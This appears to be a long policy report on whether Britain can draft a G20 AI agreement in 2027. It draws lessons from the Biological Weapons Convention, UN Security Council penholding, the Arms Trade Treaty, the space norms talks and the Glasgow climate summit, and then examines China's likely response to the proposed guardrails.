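| Help for victims | If the Council concludes that an attack took place | On request, if the Council decides that a breach has put the state in danger |

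Britain's most durable contribution was its definition of the weapons. The British draft banned agents of types and in quantities that had no peaceful justification, rather than listing specific germs. The superpowers kept this test, and it still applies to organisms that nobody could have engineered in 1971. Its drawback is that it depends on purpose, which outsiders find hard to check.

Losing the ban on use did less damage than British ministers feared. Many delegations had worried that banning use again would cast doubt on the Protocol's ban, especially for states with reservations to it. The treaty's members later made up for most of the omission by agreeing at several review conferences, starting with the fourth in 1996, that any use of biological weapons would effectively violate Article I.

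The research clause would have been hard to apply, because the same experiment can help somebody design a vaccine or a weapon. But dropping it left the treaty with no defined point at which permitted research becomes prohibited development. The treaty also allows work on agents for "protective" purposes. A government can therefore study a dangerous organism in secret and describe the work as defence.

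The change to investigations was the most serious, and it also damaged the clause that Morocco had saved. In the British draft, the Secretary-General's report would have given the Council the evidence it needed before states came to a victim's aid. Article VII of the treaty still requires a Council decision but no longer provides for an investigation beforehand. The new wording is wider in one respect. The Soviet delegate explained that illegal production could count as a danger even if nobody had used the weapons. But no government has worked out how to start the process. Zanders reports that when diplomats and experts rehearsed a request for help in 2016, the lack of procedures severely hampered their decisions.

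### The secret programme and the missing inspectors

After signing the treaty it had redrafted, the Soviet Union broke it by expanding its biological weapons programme, and hid much of the work in a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which the authorities blamed on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme largely from Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist who defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. NTI, an American security research organisation, writes that Moscow "supposedly" closed it that year.

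The original British text probably would not have exposed any of this. Its automatic procedure depended on a victim inviting investigators in, and at Sverdlovsk the victims lived in the country that was hiding the cause. A complaint about production would have gone to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Lothian's theory that investigations of use would also discourage stockpiling is harder to judge, because no government ever faced the prospect of them under the treaty. But Soviet planners were preparing for a war with the United States and would not have worried much about a UN report.

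The historian Susan Wright, who has worked in the British and American archives, thinks the two governments did not want the convention to provide for proper inspections. Disarmament Insight's *How arms control's past shapes its future* (2008) describes a talk in which she argued that they publicly blamed Soviet resistance but also wanted to protect companies' commercial information and possible secret activities of their own. An anonymous commenter below the report, who apparently knew the British files well, disagrees, pointing out that experts at the time thought a ban was unverifiable, that Moscow opposed intrusive inspection, and that Britain fought to the end for investigations of use. The committee's records from 1971 support that last point. They do not refute Wright, because Britain never proposed routine inspection of laboratories, and it could easily have had both technical and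 selfish reasons.

The UN later adopted, outside the treaty, something close to the investigation procedure that Mulley had proposed in 1969 and Britain had lost. In 1987 it created a mechanism for the Secretary-General to investigate alleged chemical and biological attacks, with the Geneva Protocol as its legal foundation, according to *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2025). The Security Council endorsed the mechanism a year later.

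Checking for secret production has proved much harder. Governments negotiated a verification protocol from 1995 to 2001, when the United States rejected it. In April 2002 Britain published a policy paper on strengthening the treaty. Mackintosh (2002), writing in the Financial Times, described the paper as a final attempt to secure global agreement on controls. In 2022 the treaty's members set up a working group. According to Dando and Whitby (2024), it could discuss compliance, verification and even legally binding measures, but they did not expect rapid progress.

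### Does the precedent fit AI?

Britain could propose the ban in 1968 partly because it had little to lose. Its offensive programme was long over, and a minister told MPs in March 1968 that the remaining work was only for defence (Hansard). Britain was also one of the few countries that had given up these weapons but still understood them well, and scientists at Porton Down, the defence research site, knew enough to take part in technical talks.

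On AI, Britain again has technical expertise, through AISI, and strict rules on frontier developers would burden it less than the United States or China. But other governments can see this too, and, unlike with biological weapons, Britain has not given anything up first.

The narrow subject is the easiest part of Britain's method to copy. Britain got a treaty by setting aside chemical weapons, which armies were using, and starting with biological weapons, whose military value they doubted. The equivalent for AI would be to start with incident reports. This approach delays progress on the larger problem. The 1972 treaty obliged its members to continue negotiating on chemical weapons, but they did not open a convention for signature until 1993.

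The comparison with AI is weakest on what governments would have to give up. American planners believed that biological weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal, which is why Nixon could abandon them before there was a treaty. No major power believes frontier AI adds so little, and armed forces are already using it. Unless a leading government first decides that some kind of AI development is not worth pursuing, a British draft could wait much longer for support than the 20 months between July 1969 and the Soviet change of course.

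Verification might be somewhat easier for AI than for biological weapons. Training the largest models takes data centres with many thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, which are harder to hide than a fermentation tank. But a developer can copy a finished model and run it privately, which would be about as hard to detect as research in a closed laboratory. A British text that relies on complaints after something has gone wrong will share the main weakness of the 1969 draft.

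The history is more encouraging about Britain's independence from Washington, because dependence on American technology made Britain cautious but did not stop it from tabling a draft. Britain softened its 1968 paper to suit the Americans, but the draft treaty it tabled the next year left out the verification they had demanded. At about this time it was also seeking American help to improve its Polaris nuclear missiles. According to the comment on Disarmament Insight, the Ministry of Defence seems to have worried that the quarrel over the treaty would affect those talks, though nobody states this outright in the files.

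Britain will also have the chair at Manchester, which it did not have in Geneva. In 1971 the superpowers ran the committee and could replace the British text with their own. In Young's terms, Britain provided intellectual leadership but lacked the superpowers' structural power. The United States and China could still agree on their own text in 2027, and Britain would probably have to accept it, as Godber did. To protect its clauses on reporting and outside checks, Britain would need other governments to commit to them first. In 1971 at least six countries favoured separating the facts of a complaint from the politics, but they never put forward a joint text, and the superpowers left the idea out.

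## What happened when Britain drafted texts at the United Nations and in climate talks?

Britain has plenty of practice at drafting, and in 2025 it was the sole author of 11 of the UN Security Council's 44 resolutions. Its record on contested subjects is mixed. Russia vetoed a British draft on Sudan in 2024, and talks that grew out of a British resolution on space ended without a report in 2023. India and China weakened the British line on coal at the Glasgow climate summit in 2021. The clear success is the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013. Britain started that process with six other countries, and the treaty's supporters put it to a vote after consensus failed.

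### How three countries came to hold the pen

Nothing in the UN Charter gives any member of the Security Council the right to draft its texts. The Council's presidency rotates monthly, and in the early 1990s the president usually ran the negotiations, with all 15 members taking part. Later, individual countries began to draft the texts on the same subject year after year. An article on Council procedure, *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement will sit on the Security Council in 2022*, dates the change to around 2003 and points out that France, Britain and the United States appointed themselves to the role. *The Security Council and the Power of the Pen* (2026), a study by the New York research organisation Security Council Report, dates it to the late 2000s. In November 2011 India's ambassador complained that drafting had become a "monopoly of permanent members".

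Britain leads the drafting of United Nations texts on 12 subjects, according to *The write to protect* (2025), a report by British MPs on the Foreign Affairs Committee. Nine concern particular places: Colombia, Cyprus, Libya, Myanmar, Somalia, Sudan, Yemen, the UN's office for Central Africa, and the unsettled issues between Iraq and Kuwait. The other three are peacekeeping, the protection of civilians, and women, peace and security. Britain once ruled all or part of Cyprus, Myanmar, Somalia, Sudan and Yemen, which gives it useful knowledge of them but also an awkward history with them.

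The penholder's advantage comes from the order in which it shows people the text. A former German ambassador, whom two academics quoted to the MPs, said that whoever presents the text early "more or less determines the game". The penholder usually consults the other permanent members first, sometimes with an early version, and on African subjects it now also consults the Council's three African members. Then it sends a draft to all 15 members, goes through it with them line by line, revises it, and sets a deadline after which silence counts as agreement. Renewing a peacekeeping mandate typically takes two or three weeks, so elected members who see the text late have little time to get instructions from their capitals.

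The numbers support the complaint about dominance. At the start of 2016 the United States led on eight country subjects, Britain on seven and France on six, according to Security Council Report's *October 2016 Monthly Forecast* (2016). Ten years later the three held or shared the pen on 34 of the Council's 45 active subjects. China, which does not seem to have held a pen before, took over the pen on Afghanistan in 2025 after a contest in which the United States at first resisted the change.

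Some of the countries concerned also object. Mali formally rejected France as penholder in March 2023. According to Security Council Report, Britain recently explored a Council text on what should follow the UN mission in Somalia, but dropped the idea largely because the Somali government was uncomfortable with it.

In *The UK at the United Nations Security Council* (2025), MPs on the Foreign Affairs Committee wrote that they had found "little supporting evidence" of discontent with Britain. That was a generous reading, since one of their own witnesses, Richard Gowan of the International Crisis Group, had told them of "some resentment" that the Western permanent members dominated drafting. Gowan said the anger had peaked a few years earlier and cooled once the three began to share the work. He also said that elected members privately find British-run negotiations "fairly smooth", a useful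 reputation for a government that wants to run a much larger one.

Maintaining that skill costs money, but the Foreign Office planned to cut the programme budget of the directorate that handles the UN from £52.8 million to £18.3 million in a single year. The department's top official also expected it to lose between 15 and 25 percent of its staff. The Foreign Office would have to supply many of the diplomats for an AI negotiation in 2027.

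### Does Britain share the pen?

Britain sometimes shares its role as penholder, or lead drafter, at the UN Security Council, but on its own terms. Germany joined it as penholder on Darfur and on Libyan sanctions in 2019. When another elected member asked about sharing the role on Libya in 2021, it was told that Germany had been an exception. Mexico shared the role on Colombia for a year in 2022, after which Britain resumed it alone.

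Britain's best result as a drafter was a statement on the UN's office in Central Africa, which the Security Council issued in November 2024. The Council had failed to agree on one since 2019, mainly because members disagreed over references to climate change. Mozambique shared the drafting with Britain in 2024 and reportedly played a key part in winning over Russia. Britain was arming Ukraine, so it could not make the case to Moscow as an African government could.

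The MPs recommended sharing each subject with at least one elected member where possible, but practice has moved the other way. In Security Council Report's list of resolutions for 2025, the United States shared the pen on seven and France on two, while Britain was sole penholder on all 11 of its resolutions. Some of this may be chance, since many of the British resolutions were renewals that attract few volunteers. Even so, holding the pen alone is an odd habit for a government that wants to be seen as a broker.

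The three African members of the Security Council do not always want to co-author texts. A co-author has to defend compromises, and the work takes staff that a small mission may not have. These members have sometimes preferred to advise the penholder from outside, where they can press their own demands without having to balance everyone else's. With an AI text, Britain would be mistaken to treat listing a developing country as co-author as proof that the country had influenced the contents.

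### The Sudan draft

Sudan's army and a paramilitary force, the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), have been at war since April 2023. Britain drafted two resolutions on the war that the Security Council adopted in March and June 2024, with only Russia abstaining. The Council demanded in the June resolution that the RSF end its siege of the city of El Fasher.

In November Britain tried again, this time with Sierra Leone as co-author. Under the new draft, the Council would have called on both sides to stop fighting, let in aid and keep the promises they made in Jeddah in 2023 to protect civilians. It would also have asked for a mechanism to check that they did, but it would not have sent troops. Sierra Leone's delegate explained the decision to co-author by recalling his country's civil war and the UN mission there, which the Council had told in 1999 to protect civilians.

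Russia vetoed the text on 18 November. The other fourteen members voted for it, including all three African members and China, which is often Russia's ally (Lederer, 2024, *Russia vetoes UN resolution calling for immediate cease-fire*).

The official record, the UN Security Council's *Reports of the Secretary-General on the Sudan and South Sudan* (2024), shows that the objections were partly about drafting. Russia's delegate, Dmitry Polyanskiy, said the British drafters had gone to great lengths to remove references to Sudan's government from the key passages. He also said they had replaced the earlier demand to end the siege with a weaker one, that the RSF should stop attacking civilians. The American delegate instead described the draft as demanding that the RSF stop its attacks on El Fasher and elsewhere.

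Two governments that voted yes had similar reservations. Algeria was "not at ease" with putting a recognised government on an equal footing with the RSF. China complained that the drafters had not fully taken up constructive proposals from other members. Sudan's delegate rejected the description of the war as one between two parties and asked the Council to support a national plan for protecting civilians. So the draft was less popular than one would think from its 14 votes, though none of these objections obliged Russia to block it.

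Better consultation probably would not have saved the resolution. Security Council Report attributes the Council's divisions more to clashing interests than to faults in how penholders negotiate, and the American delegate pointed out that Russia had its own dealings with both sides in the war. But Russia was not refusing everything Britain put forward. Less than three weeks earlier, it had let through the Central African statement, which also came from Britain and an African partner but mattered little to Russia compared with the resolution.

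Britain also presided over the Council that month. David Lammy, then foreign secretary, announced the result from the chair, then spoke for Britain and called the veto a "disgrace" and Russia "the enemy of peace". Polyanskiy thanked him for an excellent demonstration of "British neo-colonialism and snobbery". Lammy's anger was understandable, and nobody expected a second vote that day. But a British chair at the G20 will need Russia to consent, or at least not object, and a speech like Lammy's would put that at risk.

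The Council did not take up the vetoed text again. The RSF captured El Fasher in October 2025 and killed large numbers of civilians.

### Seven authors for an arms treaty

Until 2013 no global treaty regulated the trade in conventional weapons such as rifles, tanks and warplanes. Campaigners often said that international law controlled bananas more tightly, a comparison that the United Nations' *Arms Trade Treaty* repeats in its legal history. A group of Nobel peace laureates and a coalition of charities had called for a treaty for years before Britain's foreign secretary, Jack Straw, took up the idea in the mid-2000s.

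On 24 July 2006 Britain presented a draft General Assembly resolution on an arms trade treaty together with Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Finland, Japan and Kenya, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Arms Trade Treaty*. The group had members from Africa, Asia, Europe, Latin America and the Pacific. Costa Rica has no army, Kenya had suffered from guns smuggled across its borders, and Britain was one of the world's largest arms exporters, so critics could not easily dismiss the idea as the work of either idealists or arms dealers.

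The proposal was also modest, since the seven asked only for a study of whether a treaty was feasible and what it might cover. In the Assembly's disarmament committee that October, 139 countries voted for the resolution and only the United States voted against it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Arms Trade Treaty Effort Endorsed*. Two dozen major arms buyers and sellers, including China, India and Russia, abstained.

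The United States changed its position in 2009 under President Obama, but insisted that the negotiating conference work by consensus. The co-authors accepted, which brought the largest exporter into the talks but gave every participant a veto.

None of the seven gave Britain the chair. Roberto García Moritán, an Argentine diplomat, ran the preparatory meetings and the first full conference in July 2012. Many delegations thought they could accept his draft, but on the last day the United States asked for more time, and Russia and others followed. That December the Assembly called a final conference, and the co-authors' foreign ministers welcomed the decision in a joint declaration (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2012). The Assembly's resolution required the conference's president to report back as soon as the talks ended, so supporters had a way to carry on if consensus failed again.

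The final conference on the Arms Trade Treaty, held in March 2013 under Peter Woolcott of Australia, failed when Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked his text on 28 March. Kenya, speaking for a group that included Britain and the United States, said they would take the text to the General Assembly. The Assembly adopted it five days later by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. Only Iran, North Korea and Syria voted against. That autumn the seven drafting states produced another joint text, the UN General Assembly's *The Arms Trade Treaty* (2013), which lists the resolutions that led to the treaty, going back to 2006.

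Under the treaty, states must not export weapons if they know the buyer would use them for genocide or certain war crimes, and they must assess the risk of other serious abuses. It came into force in December 2014, and more than 110 states have joined. But few would have predicted from their votes how the three countries that matter most for an AI agreement behaved.

| | 2006 | 2013 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
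| United States | Against | In favour | Signed in 2013 but never ratified; President Trump renounced the signature in 2019 |
| China | Abstained | Abstained | Joined in 2020 |
| India | Abstained | Abstained | Has not signed |

China objected in 2013 to adopting an arms control treaty by a vote. But a few months after Trump pulled the United States out, when joining made China look good by comparison, it announced that it would join. India thought the text favoured exporting countries over importing ones and was too weak on terrorists and other armed groups, and it has not changed its position.

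Britain still faced arguments about its own conduct after co-writing the rules. In 2019 the Court of Appeal in London found that ministers had licensed arms sales to Saudi Arabia unlawfully, because they had not properly assessed whether earlier Saudi air strikes in Yemen had broken the laws of war. The government redid the assessment and resumed licensing the next year. Other states are likely to watch Britain's conduct just as closely if it helps write AI rules.

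### Responsible behaviour in space

By 2020, talks on weapons in space had been stuck for decades. In 2008, Russia and China had proposed a treaty against placing weapons in orbit, which they revised in 2014. The United States and its allies objected that nobody could define a space weapon, because a satellite that can repair another can also damage it. They also objected that the draft would not stop countries from building ground-based missiles to shoot down satellites.

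Britain tried to regulate what states do in space rather than what they own. In a British-led resolution, *Reducing space threats through norms, rules and principles of responsible behaviours* (2020), the UN General Assembly asked governments to tell the Secretary-General which actions they considered responsible, irresponsible or threatening. *The UK process on norms and space security*, an analysis by the Canadian peace organisation Project Ploughshares, describes the resolution as an attempt to get round the deadlock. The drafting was clever because governments could answer without accepting any definition or giving anything up.

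The Assembly adopted the resolution on 7 December 2020 by 164 votes to 12, with 6 abstentions, according to its voting record. The 12 included Iran, North Korea and Syria, as well as China and Russia, which suspected that voluntary norms were meant to replace the binding treaty they had proposed.

Britain's conduct in the same committee probably strengthened that suspicion. When Russia proposed a rival text, a pledge not to be the first to place weapons in space, an American diplomat spoke against it on behalf of the United States, Britain and France, according to a UN General Assembly record. The three countries may well have been right about the pledge's flaws, but Britain had let the United States speak for it against a rival to its own new approach, which was supposed to be neutral.

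In 2021 the Assembly voted, again over Chinese and Russian opposition, to set up a working group open to every member state. Hellmut Lagos of Chile chaired its four sessions in 2022 and 2023. Delegations discussed risks such as debris from missile tests, satellites that stealthily approach others, and interference with satellite signals. The group needed consensus to adopt a report, and when its last session ended on 1 September 2023, Russia would not accept even a procedural one. Lagos could only issue a summary under his own name.

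Britain and the Russian and Chinese side then each got the General Assembly to create a follow-up group, and in 2024 members merged the two into one that runs until 2028. Britain kept its subject, behaviour, on the agenda, but the merged group's mandate also covers binding rules, the Russian and Chinese subject.

The approach did have one practical result outside the working group. In April 2022 the United States promised not to test ground-launched missiles that destroy satellites, and Britain made the same promise that October. More than 30 other countries have since joined them, but China, India and Russia, which have all carried out such tests, have not. For AI, the equivalent would be a promise not to do one specific dangerous thing, such as letting a model retrain itself without a person's approval. Britain could quickly get a respectable number of countries to sign, but the countries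 whose signatures it most needs probably wouldn't.

### "Phase-out" and "phase down"

Britain chaired the Glasgow climate summit in November 2021, and its presidency, led by the minister Alok Sharma, drafted the main political text and revised it as delegations responded. The first version, published on 10 November, included a call for parties to speed up "the phasing-out of coal and subsidies for fossil fuels". No previous decision of a UN climate summit had mentioned coal.

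Two days later the text covered only "unabated" coal power, meaning plants that do not capture their emissions, and only "inefficient" subsidies. By the morning of the final day, governments were to accelerate "efforts towards" the phase-out, so the line had become easier to accept and harder to break with each change.

Even after these concessions, China and India told Sharma shortly before the closing session that they could not accept "phase-out". Sharma, the American envoy John Kerry and the chief Chinese, Indian and European negotiators worked out a solution in small private meetings. India's environment minister, Bhupender Yadav, then read a new version from the floor, in which countries would "phase down" coal power. The United States and China had used that phrase in a joint declaration three days earlier, so the Americans were poorly placed to object.

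Switzerland, the Marshall Islands, Fiji and Mexico protested, some at the wording and some at how a few large countries had settled it. None of them blocked the decision, because they would have lost the rest of the package. Sharma apologised for how the process had unfolded, then stopped speaking, close to tears. The next day he said that China and India would have to explain themselves to the countries most at risk from climate change.

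India had a reasonable case. It depended on coal for about 70 percent of its electricity, while Britain had already replaced nearly all of its own coal power with gas and wind. A sentence about coal that left out oil and gas burdened India much more than rich countries. A British clause on AI could look just as lopsided if, for example, it restricted the open models that developing countries rely on but not the closed ones that American companies sell.

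Private bargaining had helped to ruin the Copenhagen summit in 2009. In Glasgow the parties complained but adopted the text, probably because they had watched the presidency's drafts develop in public for days and thought the rest was worth having. At the Dubai summit in 2023, governments again agreed to phase down unabated coal power, so the weaker wording that India read out in the last hour in Glasgow has become the starting point for later talks.

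Britain also led a separate, stronger statement on coal. More than 40 countries signed it early in the summit, promising to move away from unabated coal power in the 2030s for major economies and in the 2040s for the rest. China, India and the United States did not sign.

Governments had argued for six years over rules for trading carbon credits between countries, the most technical issue settled at the summit. Sharma asked ministers from Norway and Singapore to lead the consultations, and the parties agreed on a full set of rules in Glasgow.

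### What went with success?

| Text | Britain's co-authors | Chair | How the final decision worked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms Trade Treaty | Six countries from five regions | Argentina, then Australia | Consensus, then a vote | Binding treaty |
| Space norms | Other sponsors, under British leadership | Chile | Consensus | No agreed report |
| Glasgow coal line | None | Britain | Consensus | Agreement on weaker wording |
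| Sudan draft | Sierra Leone | Britain | A vote, with vetoes | Russian veto |

The Arms Trade Treaty was the only text in the table that had co-authors from the South, a chair from another country, and a vote that no single state could block. The vote seems to have mattered most. Sierra Leone's support did not save the Sudan draft, and a Chilean chair did not save the space talks, because in each case one government could block agreement. Iran, North Korea and Syria would have blocked the arms treaty too if its supporters had kept to consensus.

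The co-authors and outside chairs probably made the vote winnable. Governments that had spent seven years helping to write the text, under diplomats who did not work for Britain, its best-known sponsor, had reasons to defend it at the end. The British draft that became the Biological Weapons Convention had no such group behind it, and the superpowers rewrote it.

Four cases cannot prove a rule, particularly four that stand out because something dramatic happened in them. Britain's 11 Security Council resolutions of 2025 all passed without a co-author, and a sample of those would suggest that Britain should write everything itself. The four cases also differ in too many other ways. The arms treaty had a large public campaign behind it and an American president who wanted it, while the space talks took place during Russia's war in Ukraine. Voting can also leave major countries out. The Glasgow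 line is weak but covers China, India and the United States, whereas only one of those three has joined the arms treaty, which was adopted by vote.

Britain cannot outvote an objector at the Manchester summit, but it could arrange a second forum in advance, as the arms treaty's sponsors did in December 2012. Argentina, Australia and Japan, three of Britain's six partners in 2006, are in the G20. If they and a few developing countries agreed early in 2027 to take the compact to the General Assembly should the summit deadlock, a government would gain much less by blocking it at the summit.

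## Would China accept a text written in London?

China would probably sign a British-drafted declaration that humans must keep control of AI, because its government has supported that principle since 2023. It would be much less willing to accept British wording on who may inspect AI developers, and it wants new rules to come from the United Nations. Chinese officials have also begun to question Britain's credibility on the subject.

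### What has Beijing said?

China's clearest statement came on 4 November 2026, after Britain's National Cyber Security Centre forecast that China was "highly likely" to use AI routinely for hacking by 2028. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused Britain of reviving old hacking allegations to hold back China's AI industry. Mao said this would damage "the UK's credibility in global cooperation on AI safety governance", according to Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026). Mao also wanted the UN to write any new rules on AI and cybersecurity.

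The next day, Sputnik's *媒体：2027年G20峰会主题将是制定人工智能全球标准* (2026) summarised an interview with The Economist about Burnham's G20 plans. Britain hoped to mediate between the United States and China, using AISI's research as a basis, though Burnham admitted it would be hard to find controls both would accept. The cyber centre had just described China as Britain's "most sophisticated and sustained" cyber challenge, which is unusual for a country hoping to mediate. But the forecast may well be right, and the centre has to warn British companies about hackers even if doing so makes the G20 talks harder.

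Contact between the leaders has been friendlier. Burnham phoned President Xi Jinping on 8 September. Xinhua's *习近平同英国首相伯纳姆通电话* (2026), the Chinese account, reports that Xi called both countries major technology powers and wanted them to coordinate more in the UN, the G20 and the World Trade Organization. Burnham recalled Xi's 2015 visit to Manchester and promised continuity in British policy. Downing Street's summary, quoted in The Straits Times' *China’s Xi tells UK’s Burnham they have more common interests than differences* (2026), covers economic growth, Ukraine, Hong Kong and human rights. Neither account mentions AI, although Burnham asked the UN for global AI standards about two weeks later. Keir Starmer's trip to Beijing in January brought visa-free travel for Britons and lower tariffs on whisky, but apparently no agreement on AI.

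Disputes over spying constantly strain relations between Britain and China. In June, after a warning from MI5, Britain's domestic security service, and its Five Eyes partners, the Chinese embassy in London called the alliance the real threat to peaceful countries, according to Global Times' *Chinese embassy spokesperson strongly condemns UK intelligence agency* (2026). Global Times' *Chinese embassy rejects MI5 head’s claims* (2026) reported that in October the embassy dismissed further claims by the head of MI5 as slander. These disputes matter for the compact because AISI works with British security agencies, and Chinese officials who distrust the agencies will probably distrust the institute's requests for information too.

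Britain has also joined an American-led group that China dislikes. On 16 November a reporter asked Mao about the declaration on protecting AI technology that the United States had signed with Britain and eight other countries. Mao did not name Britain, but answered that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed circles around it, according to Jiemian's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理，不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026).

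The Chinese government had apparently not responded publicly to the Manchester Compact by 5 December. The Chinese news site ifeng covered the announcement within hours in *AI或逼近自我进化临界点，英国首相划出红线，谷歌DeepMind CEO表态支持* (2026), a neutral summary that opens with praise from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and quotes no Chinese official. It translates Burnham's "line in the sand" as a "red line", a stronger phrase that Chinese diplomats often use about Taiwan. Little can be inferred from the official silence so far, because the proposal is only days old and China has no reason to commit itself before seeing a draft.

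### What does China want from AI rules?

Chinese officials have made much the same demands since Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. They want the UN to be the main channel for AI rules, and they want every country, whatever its size or political system, to have an equal right to develop and use AI. The initiative also opposes technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain. These objections are aimed mainly at the United States, which has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022.

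China has followed the initiative with proposals of its own:

- In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. It passed by consensus with more than 140 co-sponsors.
- In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with its headquarters in Shanghai. The government published a 13-point action plan on AI governance the same day.
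- By September 2026 China had established the organisation, according to a reporter's question in Sputnik's account of a foreign ministry briefing.
- On 14 September 2026 Chinese authorities released version 3.0 of their AI Safety Governance Framework, which updates their classification of risks and recommends countermeasures, Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) reported.

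The new organisation is probably the rival framework that Kazakhstan joined, to the annoyance of the State Department. It gives China an alternative to a British process, in a forum where China is the host and can write the first draft. It also weakens the Chinese argument that AI rules belong at the UN. China has also taken part in British, French and Indian summits outside the UN, so its preference for the UN is sincere but flexible. China can expect more support from developing countries in the General Assembly than in the G20, where about half the members belong to the American-led Pax Silica.

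Beijing is less comfortable with talk of slowing AI development. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked AI companies to advance their models more slowly. Guo Jiakun, another foreign ministry spokesperson, responded that "fear-mongering" would only disrupt global governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). But when reporters asked again a day later, Guo called for stronger safeguards to stop AI from getting out of control. A British drafter could reconcile the two answers by requiring safeguards without limiting the speed of development. Burnham's warning of a "dangerous tipping point" would fit better in speeches than in the text.

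### How would the four guardrails fare?

China already does something similar to each of Burnham's guardrails at home. Its objections would mostly be to letting foreigners take part.

| Guardrail | What China already supports or requires | What it would probably resist |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | Human control of AI at all times, under the 2023 initiative | Outside powers to order a developer to stop |
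| Openness about risk | Rapid reports of cyber incidents to Chinese authorities | Sending technical details to other governments |
| Independent checks | Government assessment of public AI services before launch | Foreign or private experts inside AI companies |
| Public benefit | AI "for good and for all" | Limits on open models, or on which countries get AI |

Human control would be the easiest point to agree on. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. After Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen in November 2026, the Chinese account of the talks called for keeping AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). That phrase is very close to Burnham's wording.

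However, the two governments may mean different things by "control". Chinese rules on generative AI require its output to reflect "core socialist values", so for Chinese regulators an AI system that criticises the Communist Party is also out of control. Burnham said in the Prime Minister's Office announcement that "elected governments serving the public" must shape AI's future, wording that China would not accept in a negotiated text.

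Translation is also a difficulty, because Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. In the Global Times report of 4 November, Mao doubted Britain's credibility on AI "safety" governance, but in Xinhua's *China expresses grave concern over speculative accusation brought by UK* (2026), the same remark is about AI "security" governance. Britain changed "Safety" to "Security" in its institute's name to mark a change in its work, but a Chinese reader would barely notice the difference. The compact would need to list the dangers it covers, or China could read "AI safety" as including the control of political speech.

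Chinese law on incident reporting is already stricter than the British plan. Since November 2025 operators of critical infrastructure in China have had to report serious cyber incidents within an hour, whereas Britain's cyber bill would allow 24 hours. China's 2025 action plan also supports sharing information about AI threats. But Chinese rules from 2021 forbid companies from giving details of undisclosed software flaws to any foreign organisation except the product's maker. China would therefore want companies to report only to Beijing, which would decide what to tell other governments. The United States is likely to want much the same for its own companies, so one clause might satisfy both countries.

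Independent checks would be the hardest part to agree on. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to cooperate with government inspectors and explain their training data and algorithms if asked. Those that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment. The Chinese state is therefore used to having developers examined, but by examiners it chooses. Burnham's idea of embedded experts might require a British expert to work inside DeepSeek, and a Chinese official who calls the Five Eyes the world's largest spying network would not allow that.

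China has accepted foreign inspectors in other fields. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and has let the treaty's inspectors into its chemical plants ever since. They work for an international organisation to which China belongs, under rules that limit what they may see. China might eventually accept something similar for AI, but the G20 cannot create such an organisation in 2027. Britain could realistically get, at most, a promise from each government to examine its own developers and publish the results in a common format. Each government would then have to trust the others' accounts of their own companies, including China's and America's.

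On the public benefit guardrail, Burnham told MPs that developers should "concentrate these models in the hands of good actors", according to Byrne's transcript. China would ask who decides which actors are good. Chinese companies make the best open models and give them to anyone, so a rule against open release would hurt China more than the United States. If the clause allowed governments to treat whole countries as bad actors, China would see it as another export control.

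The Security Council solved a similar problem in Resolution 1540, which it adopted unanimously in April 2004. The resolution requires every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from "non-state actors", which it defines as people or groups acting without any state's lawful authority. Britain co-sponsored it, and China voted for it after the sponsors dropped wording on intercepting ships. A British drafter could replace "bad actors" with this definition. The clause would then cover terrorists and criminals, whom China also fears, but not hackers who work for a government.

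### Does China need a go-between?

China and the United States already talk to each other about AI, so neither needs Britain to pass messages between them. In September Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, announced that he and Vice-Premier He Lifeng had agreed on a formal channel, including an emergency line for AI incidents. Beijing Daily's *中美是否同意建立关于AI安全的紧急联络热线？外交部回应* (2026) reports that a New York Times reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry on 24 September to confirm this.

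Four days later another reporter suggested to Guo that the new channel for AI emergencies followed the American approach, which is limited to safety and warnings between particular parties. China had previously favoured a broader, multilateral approach that included ethical rules. Guo replied that the UN should remain the main channel and that China was also willing to talk to the United States, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). His reported reply did not mention the emergency channel.

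Little of what the two governments have agreed is in writing. After the Shenzhen talks, Trump said that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, Thorbecke reported. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that this appears in no written statement from the talks. Britain could help by turning such remarks into clauses that both sides and the other G20 members could accept. It would mostly be writing down what the two larger powers had already decided. Similarly, the final wording on coal at the Glasgow climate summit came from a joint American and Chinese declaration.

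Britain would be more useful if the direct talks broke down, as they have before. China suspended climate and military talks with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In July 2024 it suspended arms control talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan. The Chinese defence minister also declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon. An incident system with 20 member governments would be harder to suspend over a quarrel between two of them, and Britain could pass on a warning that one side did not want to take directly from the other.

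China also has its own reasons not to make an AI agreement with Washington alone. In June Mao said that AI was "not the exclusive domain of major countries", according to Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026). A private deal with the United States would look bad to the developing countries whose support China seeks at the UN. Negotiating a text through the G20 would include some of them, but China could do the same through the UN or its own organisation without British help.

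### The case for talking to China

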